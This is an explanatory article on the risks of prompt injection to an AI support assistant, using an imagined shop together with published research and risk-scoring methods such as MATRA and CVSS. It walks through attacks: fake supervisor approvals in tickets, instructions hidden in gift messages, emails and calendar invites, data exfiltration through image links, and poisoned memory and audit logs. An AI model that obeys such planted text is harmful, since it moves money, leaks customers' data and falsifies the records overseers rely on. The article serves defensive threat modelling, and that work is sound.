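# What prompt injection puts at risk: sensitive tools, conversation history and user data, and trustworthy records

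## How prompt injection works and what it can reach

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, an AI system that reads text and writes a continuation of it. An attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's. When chatbots could only reply with text, this usually just embarrassed their owners. Companies have since connected language models to mailboxes, payment systems and customer databases, where the same attack can move money or private data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in a system with permission to write to a database.

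Jailbreaking, a related term, means getting a model to break its maker's safety rules. A prompt injection can aim to do this, but a thief who wants a refund doesn't need to jailbreak the model, because issuing refunds breaks no safety rule and may be the model's job.

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that handles 2,000 tickets a day. A language model reads and writes the text, and a program around it runs five tools. They look up orders, issue refunds of up to $500, send email, update customer records and search a knowledge base of policies and product information. The assistant also keeps notes on customers so that they don't have to explain a problem again when they return. It keeps an audit log too, which records each action with the time, the amount and a short reason that the model supplies.

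### What the model reads

The model keeps nothing between steps. For each call, the shop's program assembles one long text, called the context, and sends all of it to the model. The shop's context contains five kinds of material.

| Part of the context | What it holds | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's standing instructions: refund policy, tone, descriptions of the tools | The shop |
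| Conversation | The customer's messages and the assistant's earlier replies | The customer and the model |
| Retrieved documents | Knowledge-base articles that match the question | Shop staff, and suppliers whose product texts the shop copied in |
| Memory | Notes from earlier tickets | The model, paraphrasing what customers wrote |
| Tool results | Order details, delivery address, gift message | The shop's database, plus whatever customers typed into its fields |

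The system prompt is the only input the shop writes entirely itself. The order database can be trusted for prices and dates, but its gift-message field holds whatever a stranger typed at checkout.

The model uses this text to produce either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If the model produces a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. A model in this kind of loop is an agent. One ticket may take several rounds, and the text in the context at each round influences everything the model produces afterward.

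### Why there is no reliable mark between instructions and data

The developer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Programmers built services on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, by joining a fixed instruction, such as one to translate, to whatever the user typed. Goodside typed a sentence telling the model to disregard the instruction and output a phrase Goodside had chosen, and the model did so. It did so again after Goodside added a warning about this trick to the fixed instruction.

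Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the site pastes it into a real command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would keep instructions and input separate in the same way. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and that attacks in the input field still worked. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* to having no idea how to beat it reliably. By April 2023, Willison doubted that this separation was possible at all with the current architecture of language models.

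The reason is that a language model processes all text with a single procedure, whereas a database engine has one procedure for executing commands and another for storing values. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, describes the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens".

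Developers have since begun to wrap each part of the context in tags that name a role, such as system, user or tool. The companies that make the models train them to rank a system prompt above a user's message and to treat tool results as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by these tags. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to guess the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the difference that the tag makes. They then put messages from real users inside tool tags and ran the classifier on those. Text that sounded like a user's request still registered as user text. The classifier gave the messages, on average, a 76% to 88% probability of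 being user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

This misreading correlates with successful attacks. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a private file, using the same command each time and varying only the framing around it. The attacks worked 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most. Some of the most effective framings stated that the user had written what followed.

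Well-known injections often fail against recent models, even though the models misread the source of text this badly. Ye and colleagues think this is because the models have learned what common attacks look like. In one of their tests, a standard injection on a web page mostly failed, but the same command succeeded in 56% to 70% of runs when they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that resistance comes from recognising familiar patterns, and a defence of that sort is weakest against unfamiliar ones. However, the classifier work covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether the strongest systems of late 2026 confuse roles to the same degree is an open question.

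### Direct and indirect injection

Goodside's examples were direct injection, in which the attacker is also the user and types straight into the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text that the model will later read while working for somebody else. The attacker needs no account on the system and may never see it.

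Greshake and colleagues listed several ways to deliver such text. An attacker can put it on a web page that a search will turn up, or in an email that an assistant processes automatically. A user can bring it in by copying a passage from the attacker's site into a chat. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves less for a filter to catch. To test these methods, they built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 with access to search, email, an address book and a small memory store. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to forward the injection to people in the address book, so that it could spread between mailboxes like a computer worm. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, causing it to coax a user into giving a name and then offer a link designed to carry that name to the attacker. These demonstrations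 on 2023 systems show that the routes exist, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed today.

These routes are still in use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found against its browser agent. A planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. Criminals are trying prompt injection too. Mascellino (2026) reported in July, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In the same month, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted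 four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days.

The shop has to expect both direct and indirect injection. A customer who types instructions to the assistant into a ticket is injecting directly. A supplier who hides instructions in a product description, or a buyer who puts them in a gift message, is injecting indirectly, and the instructions reach the assistant when someone else's ticket brings that text into the context. A dishonest customer starts with a ticket about their own order and can reach other people's data only if the lookup tool will fetch any order number it receives. With indirect injection, an honest customer's address, order and notes are already in the context when the hidden instructions take effect.

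### From a ticket to a refund

A customer falsely claims that a $480 coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's policy requires a photo for damage claims. In one sentence near the end of the message, worded like an internal note from the shop, the customer writes that a supervisor has already approved the refund and no photo is needed.

1. The shop's mail server accepts the message and opens a ticket. The message has no attachment and no code in it, so a virus scanner finds nothing.
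2. The program assembles the context: system prompt, notes on this customer, the ticket. The extra sentence sits inside the user tag with the rest of the message.
3. The model outputs a call to look up the order. The program runs it and appends the result, which confirms that the machine exists, cost $480 and arrived on Tuesday. All of this is true, and all of it makes the claim more plausible.
4. On the next round the context contains both the photo rule and the false approval. If the injection works, the model outputs a refund call with the order number, the amount and a reason: approved by supervisor.
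5. The program checks that the call is well formed and that the amount is under $500. It then sends the refund to the payment provider with the shop's own credentials.
6. The model writes a friendly confirmation to the customer. It also saves a note that a supervisor vouched for this customer's claim.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a source one party controls to a component another party relies on. The customer's sentence crosses an obvious one when it enters the context. The refund call crosses another that is easy to overlook, because the call comes from the shop's own software and looks like internal traffic even though the customer has influenced its contents. The program at step 5 checks only the request's form and whether the amount is within the ceiling. It doesn't check whether a supervisor approved anything, though it could have looked that up in a system the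 customer cannot write to. The note at step 6 carries the customer's words across another trust boundary, into future tickets.

### The confused deputy

The payment provider received a valid request from a party entitled to make it, and the customer never broke into anything. In computer security, this situation has been known since the 1980s as the confused deputy problem. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the file that held the company's billing records, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the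 operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none of them adequate. The compiler could not reject every file in that directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating with every addition. Hardy argued that the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would write debugging output using a capability supplied by the user, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

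The support assistant is a deputy in the same position. It has the shop's authority to pay out money, and it takes requests from people who have no such authority. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws this comparison. It argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and its operator can only reduce the risk. That seems right about the model itself. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, and a programmer could tie each write to a particular permission, but a model's output comes with no record of which sentence in the context caused it. However, the shop's payment credentials are held by the program around the model, not by the model. That program is ordinary code, and the shop can decide how much authority to give it and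 on what conditions.

### What an attacker gains

Security engineers describe harm to a system as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to some information can read it. Integrity means that data and actions are correct, and that only someone with the right to change them can do so. Availability means that the service works when people need it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang apply all three to systems built on language models. They say the integrity of tool inputs, logs and stored memories needs protecting, and they count attacks that run up the operator's bill as threats to availability. They add accountability, the ability to establish who did what and to reverse it. An asset is anything whose loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm the operator or the users. In an application like the shop's assistant, the assets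 fall into three groups according to what an attacker gets from them.

Prompt injection can let an attacker use tools that act with the shop's authority. The refund tool pays out money. The email tool can write to customers from the shop's own address, which is more useful for fraud than a forged one. The customer records tool can change a delivery address the day before a parcel leaves. Order lookup changes nothing, but it is also sensitive because it reveals private data. Attackers can also combine tools that look safe individually, such as using order lookup to find a stranger's order history and the email tool to send it outside the company.

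*The history and documents the model relies on.* An attacker who can read this material gets names, addresses, complaints and anything else customers have confided. According to the Texas slides, a backup can restore a file but "disclosure has no undo". Being able to write to the material gives an attacker lasting influence. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a test assistant, using an injection that made it save part of the attack text in its memory store. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which reactivated the injection. The injection only gave the assistant a pirate accent, but the same mechanism could have carried a harmful instruction. In the shop, the note about a supervisor who vouched for a claim would stay in the customer's file and make the next false claim more believable months later. A false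 sentence in a knowledge-base article would reach further, since it would enter the context of every ticket on that subject.

*Records and audit logs* let the shop establish what happened and reverse it, so an attacker who can shape them can hide the attack. The log entry for the coffee machine gives a supervisor's approval as the reason for the refund. Those are the attacker's words, but an auditor who skims the log will see an ordinary refund. An attacker can also tell the agent to hide what it does. In an example from the Texas slides, a hidden passage in an email directs the agent to delete files and never mention it. Concealment is useful mainly because it lets the other harms continue. A customer who gets one false refund can come back for another next week if nobody notices. Once somebody does notice, the shop has to work out which past refunds were genuine from records that the same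 customer helped to write.

### Why the work starts from assets

Models have become much better at resisting injections, but the shop still needs to protect its assets in case one succeeds. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a benchmark on which attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. In December 2025, OpenAI said the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Schneier thinks prevention is impossible in the general case. A commenter under his post disagreed, arguing that the supporting paper was about jailbreaks and that a different architecture might keep instructions and data apart. The shop has to run its assistant on the models that exist, and even a low success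 rate leaves it at risk because attackers can easily send another email.

Suppose one ticket in a hundred carries an injection and 0.2% of these attacks succeed, as on the benchmark, though attacks on a shop may not succeed as often. The shop would then face 20 attempts a day and roughly 15 successes a year. If each success yields one refund, the $500 ceiling limits the yearly loss to $7,500, which a shop of this size might well accept. If a success can instead send out the whole customer file, even one is too many. The model is equally resistant in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from what the shop allows it to access and do.

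David C advises developers to assume this. If a system calls tools based on a model's output, an injection can do as much harm as "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". Filters that look for known attack phrases do not change this, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways. But the shop has few enough tools, notes and records to list them all, and it controls each one.

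## Listing the assets and rating the risk to each

A security review that starts from assets, and not from a catalogue of known attacks, has five steps.

1. Draw the data flows: every program, every store of data, and every route by which text or commands move between them. The shop's diagram includes the route from a supplier's product text into the knowledge base, and from there into the context.
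2. Mark the trust boundaries on the diagram.
3. List the assets that appear on it.
4. Rate how much harm would follow if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability.
5. Take the worst outcomes and trace each one backward until the path reaches text that an attacker can write. The coffee-machine fraud runs from the payment provider back to the refund call, then to the model's output, then to one sentence in a ticket.

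A badly placed trust boundary can make the rest of the risk assessment wrong. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) marks out eight trust zones in a representative healthcare assistant. It treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and every flow inside a zone as secure, so a zone that is too large hides attacks. If the shop puts its whole order database in one trusted zone because it owns the server, the assessment will treat a stranger's gift message as internal data. The boundary has to depend on who wrote the text. Another boundary belongs between the model and its tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything runs.

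It is harder to decide whether to trust the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the labels common in this research, which treat the system prompt and the user's own input as trusted and everything else, including stored memory, as untrusted. It adds that trusting the user can be a mistake. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) likewise takes the user's request as the only trusted statement of intent. This suits a personal assistant, whose user owns the mailbox and has no reason to steal from it. The shop's user is a customer, and the customer with the coffee machine is the attacker. A customer's ticket is good evidence of what they want, but it doesn't show that they are entitled to it.

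### Scoring a risk with MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) turns these steps into a scoring method for agents, adapted from a risk-assessment guide by the US standards institute NIST. After drawing the diagram and listing the assets, the reviewer identifies the threat sources, meaning the people or conditions that could cause harm, and keeps only those with a believable motive and a way in. A small shop can leave out hostile governments but keep dishonest customers. Accidents also stay on the list, because a model can damage records without an attacker, for instance by running a database update that cancels the wrong bookings.

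The system's owner then rates the impact of losing each asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Impact is low if the damage is limited and recovery is quick, moderate if the losses are noticeable and recovery takes effort and extra resources, and high if the losses are major and recovery is slow or perhaps impossible. Because the scale depends partly on recovery, a leak of customer data can rate high even if nobody can estimate the loss in money.

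Each serious combination becomes an impact scenario, which names the asset, the property lost and the harm. The reviewer puts the scenario at the root of an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a bad outcome into the steps needed to reach it. The objectives go directly below the root, and the attacker must achieve all of them. Under each objective, the reviewer lists the techniques that could achieve it, and under each technique, the routes that exist in this system. For example, indirect prompt injection is a technique, and a support email that carries the injection is a route.

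The likelihood of an attack route depends on two judgments. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires. An unskilled attacker is a high fit for an easy route, a moderate fit for one of medium difficulty and a low fit for a hard one. Residual success is the chance that the route works despite the controls already in place, and it is high where there are none. MATRA combines the two as follows.

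| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within an objective, the reviewer takes the highest likelihood among the routes, since an attacker will choose the easiest. Across objectives, the reviewer takes the lowest of those values, since the attack fails if any objective fails:

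*scenario likelihood = the minimum, over all objectives, of the maximum over that objective's routes*

Risk is likelihood times impact, each rated 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), so scores run from 1 to 9. A high-impact scenario therefore scores at least 3, however much controls reduce its likelihood. To go lower, the operator has to reduce the impact, for example by giving the agent access to fewer records.

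### A customer who steals other customers' data

Van hamme and colleagues try the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run shell commands, browse the web, send messages and keep long-term memory. In their scenario, a lone developer runs an online booking platform. The developer instructs the agent through Telegram and lets it answer customers' support emails and query the live customer database.

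The attacker is a customer with little technical skill who sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. If the attack works, the agent queries other customers' records and sends them out in a single turn. The tree has two objectives, which are to redirect the model and to get the data out. The impact is high because a leak of personal data has regulatory consequences.

The score depends on how stolen data can leave the system. The agent can send it out with a shell command or an email, or put it in the URL of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram loads the image automatically, and the request delivers the data to the attacker's server.

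| Route out | Default settings | With a network sandbox | With the sandbox, a recipient list and link cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command that contacts the attacker's server | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email | Open | Open | Approved recipients only |
| Image address in a Telegram reply | Open | Open | Removed or rewritten |
| Link in a Telegram reply, which needs a click | Partly open | Partly open | Removed or rewritten |
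| Likelihood of getting data out | High | High | Low |
| Risk | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The sandbox runs the agent's shell commands in a container with no network access. But the email tool and the Telegram replies work outside the container, so the easiest way to get data out is no harder than before and the score stays at 9. It falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who can receive email and strips suspicious addresses from replies. The likelihood of redirecting the model stays high because the agent's job is to read customers' emails, so the lower score comes entirely from limiting what a redirected model can do.

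The risk score of 3 depends on two conditions that may not hold. The first is that the list of approved recipients leaves out the attacker. The agent answers support emails, so a workable list might well include every customer, and the stolen records could then go out in an ordinary reply. The second is that the attacker, here a customer, lacks skill. In the combination table, a route with a high capability fit rates moderate even when controls nearly always stop it, which would make the risk 6. The exfiltration routes can drop to low only if they demand more skill than this customer has. Van hamme and colleagues rate a competitor as moderately capable, which would be a high fit for any route of moderate difficulty, so the same controls could leave the risk from a competitor at 6.

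### How much the scores depend on judgment

Rating a route "moderate" is a judgment, and two reviewers may judge it differently. Van hamme and colleagues accept this, but reply that deliberately coarse scales limit the problem and that a written rating at every point of the tree lets others check it. They also suggest using data from attack tests or operating logs. The written ratings are the stronger part of this reply, because two reviewers who disagree about a total can find the exact route they disagree on. Coarse scales make disagreements rarer but increase their effect on the score, since one step in likelihood can double it from 3 to 6.

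*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) scores risks in finer detail, and its results show how much a score can depend on a single judgment. The researchers attacked Google's Gemini assistants with instructions planted in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When a user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read a planted invitation and later followed its instructions. The researchers tested the attacks in their own homes and accounts, where they made the assistant open windows, start a video call and send out details of emails.

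They then rated 14 threats with a method adapted from a car-security standard. A threat's impact is its worst grade on four scales: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target and preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address, less than a day's work and an everyday question from the victim. Their scores average at least 2.5, above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". Ten of the 14 threats (71%) were rated high risk or worse, although the paper gives the figure as 73%.

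Nassi and colleagues rescored the threats assuming the assistant had defences, including user confirmations, checks on inputs and outputs, and isolation between its component agents. They judged that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level AI expertise, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The six scores then total 7 and average 1.17, just below the 1.2 upper limit for "unlikely", so the worst threats fell from critical to medium. The window of opportunity already has the top score of 3, but one more point on any of the other five factors would raise the average to 1.33 and the rating of those threats to high.

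The new scores are estimates of how hard a bypass would be. The researchers did not test attacks on an assistant with those defences. The estimates may be optimistic, because Ye and colleagues revived a failing injection just by adding text that imitated the model's reasoning. This takes no special hardware, though their agent did not ask users to confirm actions. In response to the findings, Google added user confirmations for sensitive operations, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injections. Google reported that these worked in internal tests, which included reruns of the original attacks.

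Another weakness of averaging is that high scores on other factors can make up for the difficulty of an essential step. Phishing scored 0 for user interaction because the victim has to hand over information, yet it still rated "likely" because the other five scores were high. MATRA handles this better by taking the lowest value across objectives.

Even a standard scale leaves some of the rating to judgment. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws. Its scores depend on how an attacker reaches a flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must take part. Nagaraja and Bahsi grant that improvised likelihood scales are easier to apply, but object that such scales lack standardised scoring and rarely connect to known vulnerabilities.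 Earlier researchers had found that CVSS gives individual attacks on language models scores too similar to be useful. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that it separates whole attack paths better than single attacks. But where no published vulnerability matches a step, they score it from stated assumptions, so the ratings for steps that are new to language models still depend on judgment.

The shop can calculate how likely an attacker is to achieve the objective of redirecting the model. If each injection attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, then at the 20 attempts a day estimated earlier, the chance of at least one success within a year is above 99.9%. Because the likelihood depends on the period, the shop has to choose one before rating it, and over a year it should rate this objective as high.

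### When several paths add up

Van hamme and colleagues also concede that their rule can understate the risk when several moderate paths interact. If an attacker has four independent ways to get data out and each works 30% of the time, the rule gives the highest value, 30%, but the chance that at least one works is 76%. Taking the lowest value across objectives can instead overstate the risk. If two independent objectives each succeed 50% of the time, the rule gives 50%, but both succeed only 25% of the time. This overstatement matters less for prompt injection, because one planted text usually both redirects the model and specifies where to send the data, so the objectives tend to succeed or fail together.

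They address this by looking at risk both by the easiest path and by the "full attack surface", meaning all the feasible routes together. They say this solves only part of the problem and leave a formal method for combining paths to future work. The case study gives no score for the full attack surface, so the reader cannot see how much the sandbox helped by closing one of the routes. Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare assessment has the same problem because it scores each risk by its most plausible path. Their later work with CVSS makes this somewhat less worrying, because most threats there ran through a few dominant paths and shared choke points, and using only the highest value leaves out little of the risk when one path clearly dominates.

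Scoring each scenario separately can also hide connections between them. In the shop, a false note that a supervisor vouched for a customer does modest harm by itself but makes the next refund fraud easier. A reviewer who scores corrupted notes only as a separate scenario will underrate the risk to the refund tool. Adding the false note to the refund tree as another route to fraud corrects this.

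### What other asset lists include

A tree can only help protect assets that someone has listed, and published lists vary considerably. The shortest lists cover little besides actions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* lists only tools, with those that read data as the way an injection gets in and those with side effects as its targets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists two assets, the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of data the agent can reach.

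People who build the software around agents give longer lists. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026), which describes a security layer for OpenClaw, lists five classes of asset. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes a program for running agents under permission rules, lists six. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) has a broader list for a gateway that compares each tool call with the user's request. The table sorts the assets from these lists, along with MATRA's seven and the personal assets of Gemini users, into the three groups used for the shop.

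| List | Tools | History and documents | Records and logs | Outside the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Privilege to run tools | System prompt and other hidden instructions | Audit records | Secrets, configuration, security policy |
| Jin and colleagues | External services | Files, memory and session state, tool outputs | Audit logs and traces | Credentials |
| Zhu and Wang | Write, export and administrative actions | Application data | Audit trails, records of user intent | Separation between client organisations, session policy, budget, reviewers' capacity |
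| Van hamme and colleagues | Messaging accounts | Workspace files, conversation history and memory, customer data | Bookings and invoices | Credentials, the agent application, end users |
| Nassi and colleagues | Applications, connected devices | Emails, photos, contacts, files | None | The user's live location and image, the user's mood |

The lists largely reflect what their authors set out to protect. Li's software has its own policy files and audit trail, so Li lists both as assets. Zhu and Wang's gateway can send a risky action to a person for review, so they list the reviewer's capacity. A company that copies one of these lists also copies its omissions. It should start from its own diagram and use the lists to check for anything it missed.

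The seven assets in MATRA's case study include no audit log, although the database holds bookings and invoices. The developer could therefore score every scenario in the study without asking whether an attacker had altered the evidence of what happened. Dehghantanha also leaves logs off a list of four assets, but separately raises the question of whether a later reviewer can trust them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an operating layer for long-running agents. Its assets include the records needed to explain or recover operations, which is close to a definition of the third group, trustworthy records.

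The other omission is the confidentiality of conversation history. Van hamme and colleagues list the history together with memory and rate the impact of an attacker corrupting it as moderate, but they mark its confidentiality as not applicable. That marking is hard to reconcile with their own scenario, in which the developer asks the agent why a particular customer is getting errors. A history of such questions and answers contains customers' personal details even if nobody accesses the database.

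The last column of the table lists two kinds of asset. Credentials, configuration and reviewers' attention matter mainly because other protections depend on them. A thief with the shop's payment key doesn't need the assistant, and an attacker who can change the configuration can raise the $500 refund ceiling. Zhu and Wang describe an attacker who submits plausible requests until reviewers are exhausted or approve them out of habit. Each of these assets deserves a rating at least as high as that of the most valuable thing it protects. An attacker can harm the budget and end users directly, by running up the bill for the model or using the assistant to send customers a fraudulent link. Nassi and colleagues argue that people are more likely to trust such a link from an assistant than from an email or a text message.

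### The support assistant's asset table

Suppose the shop finds that its order lookup tool accepts any order number and its email tool accepts any recipient. The attack tree for a dishonest customer who wants strangers' data then has three objectives: redirect the model, fetch someone else's order and receive the result. All three rate high. Restricting email to approved recipients doesn't lower the third, because the assistant's reply goes to the customer who opened the ticket. But the shop can make the lookup tool refuse orders that belong to anyone other than that customer. The customer would then have to find a flaw in the shop's code to fetch one, so the second objective drops to low and the risk falls from 9 to 3.

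This change doesn't protect against instructions hidden in a gift message. When the assistant reads those instructions, an honest customer's details are already in the context, so the shop also has to restrict which addresses the assistant can email.

The table uses MATRA's scales to rate the assistant before either change. Each row gives the highest-scoring scenario and its likelihood over a year. A dash means the property hardly applies.

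| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Highest-scoring scenario | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | | | | | | |
| Refund tool | – | Moderate | Low | A customer invents an approval and gets a refund | High | 6 |
| Email tool | – | High | Low | Customers get a fraudulent link from the shop's own address | High | 9 |
| **History and documents** | | | | | | |
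| Customer details and order histories | High | Moderate | Moderate | A customer receives strangers' orders in a reply | High | 9 |
| Conversations and notes | High | Moderate | Low | Text in a gift message sends an honest customer's conversation to an outsider | Moderate | 6 |
| Knowledge base | Low | Moderate | Low | A supplier's text distorts every answer about a product | Moderate | 4 |
| **Records and logs** | | | | | | |
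| Order, address and refund records | High | Moderate | High | The assistant changes a delivery address before a parcel leaves | High | 6 |
| Audit log | Moderate | High | Moderate | A customer's false claim enters the log as the reason for a refund | High | 9 |
| **Other assets** | | | | | | |
| Payment, email and database credentials | High | High | Moderate | An attacker obtains a key | Low | 3 |
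| System prompt, refund ceiling and tool permissions | Low | High | Moderate | An attacker raises the refund ceiling | Low | 3 |
| Budget for the model | – | – | Moderate | Messages set off long chains of tool calls | Moderate | 4 |
| Staff time for reviews | – | – | Moderate | Staff approve requests without reading them | Low | 2 |

The refund tool's impact is moderate because each refund is capped at $500 but the assistant can issue any number of them. The audit log scores higher because the model writes the reason for each action, so after a fraud the shop can't rely on those reasons to tell false refunds from genuine ones. Credentials score low because the program around the model holds them and never puts them in the context. That rating would rise as soon as a developer pasted a key into the system prompt.

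Staff time scores lowest only because the assistant doesn't yet ask anyone for approval. If the shop starts requiring a supervisor to approve large refunds, the refund tool's score should fall and the score for staff time should rise. The shop therefore has to redo the table whenever it adds a control, a tool or a new source of text. Switching models may change fewer ratings than adding a tool, because tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than a model's size, according to Hashemi Natanzi and Tang.

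## Deciding which tool calls may run

The shop's email tool scored 9 for risk and its refund tool scored 6, based on the program running any well-formed call the model produces. The program can instead decide whether to run each call. It needs a rule for each tool, and the right rule depends on what the tool does, whether the shop can undo its action and whose authority the tool uses.

| Tool | Effect | Can the shop undo it? | Authority it uses now | Authority the task needs |
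|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-base search | Reads public text | Nothing to undo | The shop's | Anyone's |
| Order lookup | Reads private data | No, once an outsider has seen it | The shop's, over every order | The customer's, over their own orders |
| Customer record update | Writes | Yes, until a parcel leaves | The shop's, over every record | The customer's, over their own record |
| Email | Sends | No | The shop's, to any address | A reply to this customer |
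| Refund | Spends | Partly, by charging the customer again | The shop's, up to $500 a time | The shop's, within its refund policy |
| Changing the refund ceiling or tool permissions | Administers | Yes, but not what happened in the meantime | None, because staff do this themselves | None |

The assistant has far more authority than it needs for order lookup, record updates and email, and a confused deputy misuses this surplus. Refunds are harder because customers have no authority to pay themselves. Every refund uses the shop's authority, so the program has to determine whether the shop's policy allows it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a valid credential may get an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

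These classifications go out of date. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту*, reported that a third of the connectors that link Claude and ChatGPT to outside services changed their permissions within six weeks. A shop that uses ready-made connectors should record each tool's description and permissions when it approves the tool, and stop loading the tool if either changes.

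### Why read tools need rules too

Guarding only the tools that write, send and spend leaves the tools that read unprotected. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence of this kind on a simulated network-operations desk. An agent reads a ticket, log or chat message and proposes a call to one of six mock tools. Four are routine, one reads a map of the company's internal network, and one changes the configuration of its equipment. In 80 scenarios, the text contains an injection, ranging from a blunt order to skip approval to a fake note that a manager has already agreed. Three small models ran each of these scenarios, for a total of 240 attacks.

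Without a defence, 82.5% of the attacks led to an unsafe action. Instructions to distrust the text reduced this to 25.6%. A second call to the same model, which judged the proposed action without the injected text in its input, reduced it to 10%. A fixed rule that blocked the configuration tool reduced it to 5%, but the remaining successes were all 12 attacks aimed at the network map, which had also all succeeded with no defence. In a separate set of scenarios, the fixed rule also blocked all 30 properly approved configuration changes.

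Shayoni and colleagues' alternative checks each call. Before a configuration change runs, a program outside the model looks for an approval in the company's change records and compares the approved device, settings and time window with those in the call. If anything is missing or different, the program runs a harmless diagnostic step instead. It also restricts reads of the network map. None of the 240 attacks succeeded, and all 30 approved changes went ahead.

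The zero is not strong evidence, because a correctly written check could hardly fail in these tests. The researchers assumed that attackers cannot alter the approval records, and no attack scenario came with a valid approval. The comparison with the fixed rule is more informative, although the result for reads rests on only four scenarios. A rule based on the tool's name blocked legitimate work and still let private data out. In the shop, the order lookup corresponds to the network map.

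### Three attacks and the controls they lacked

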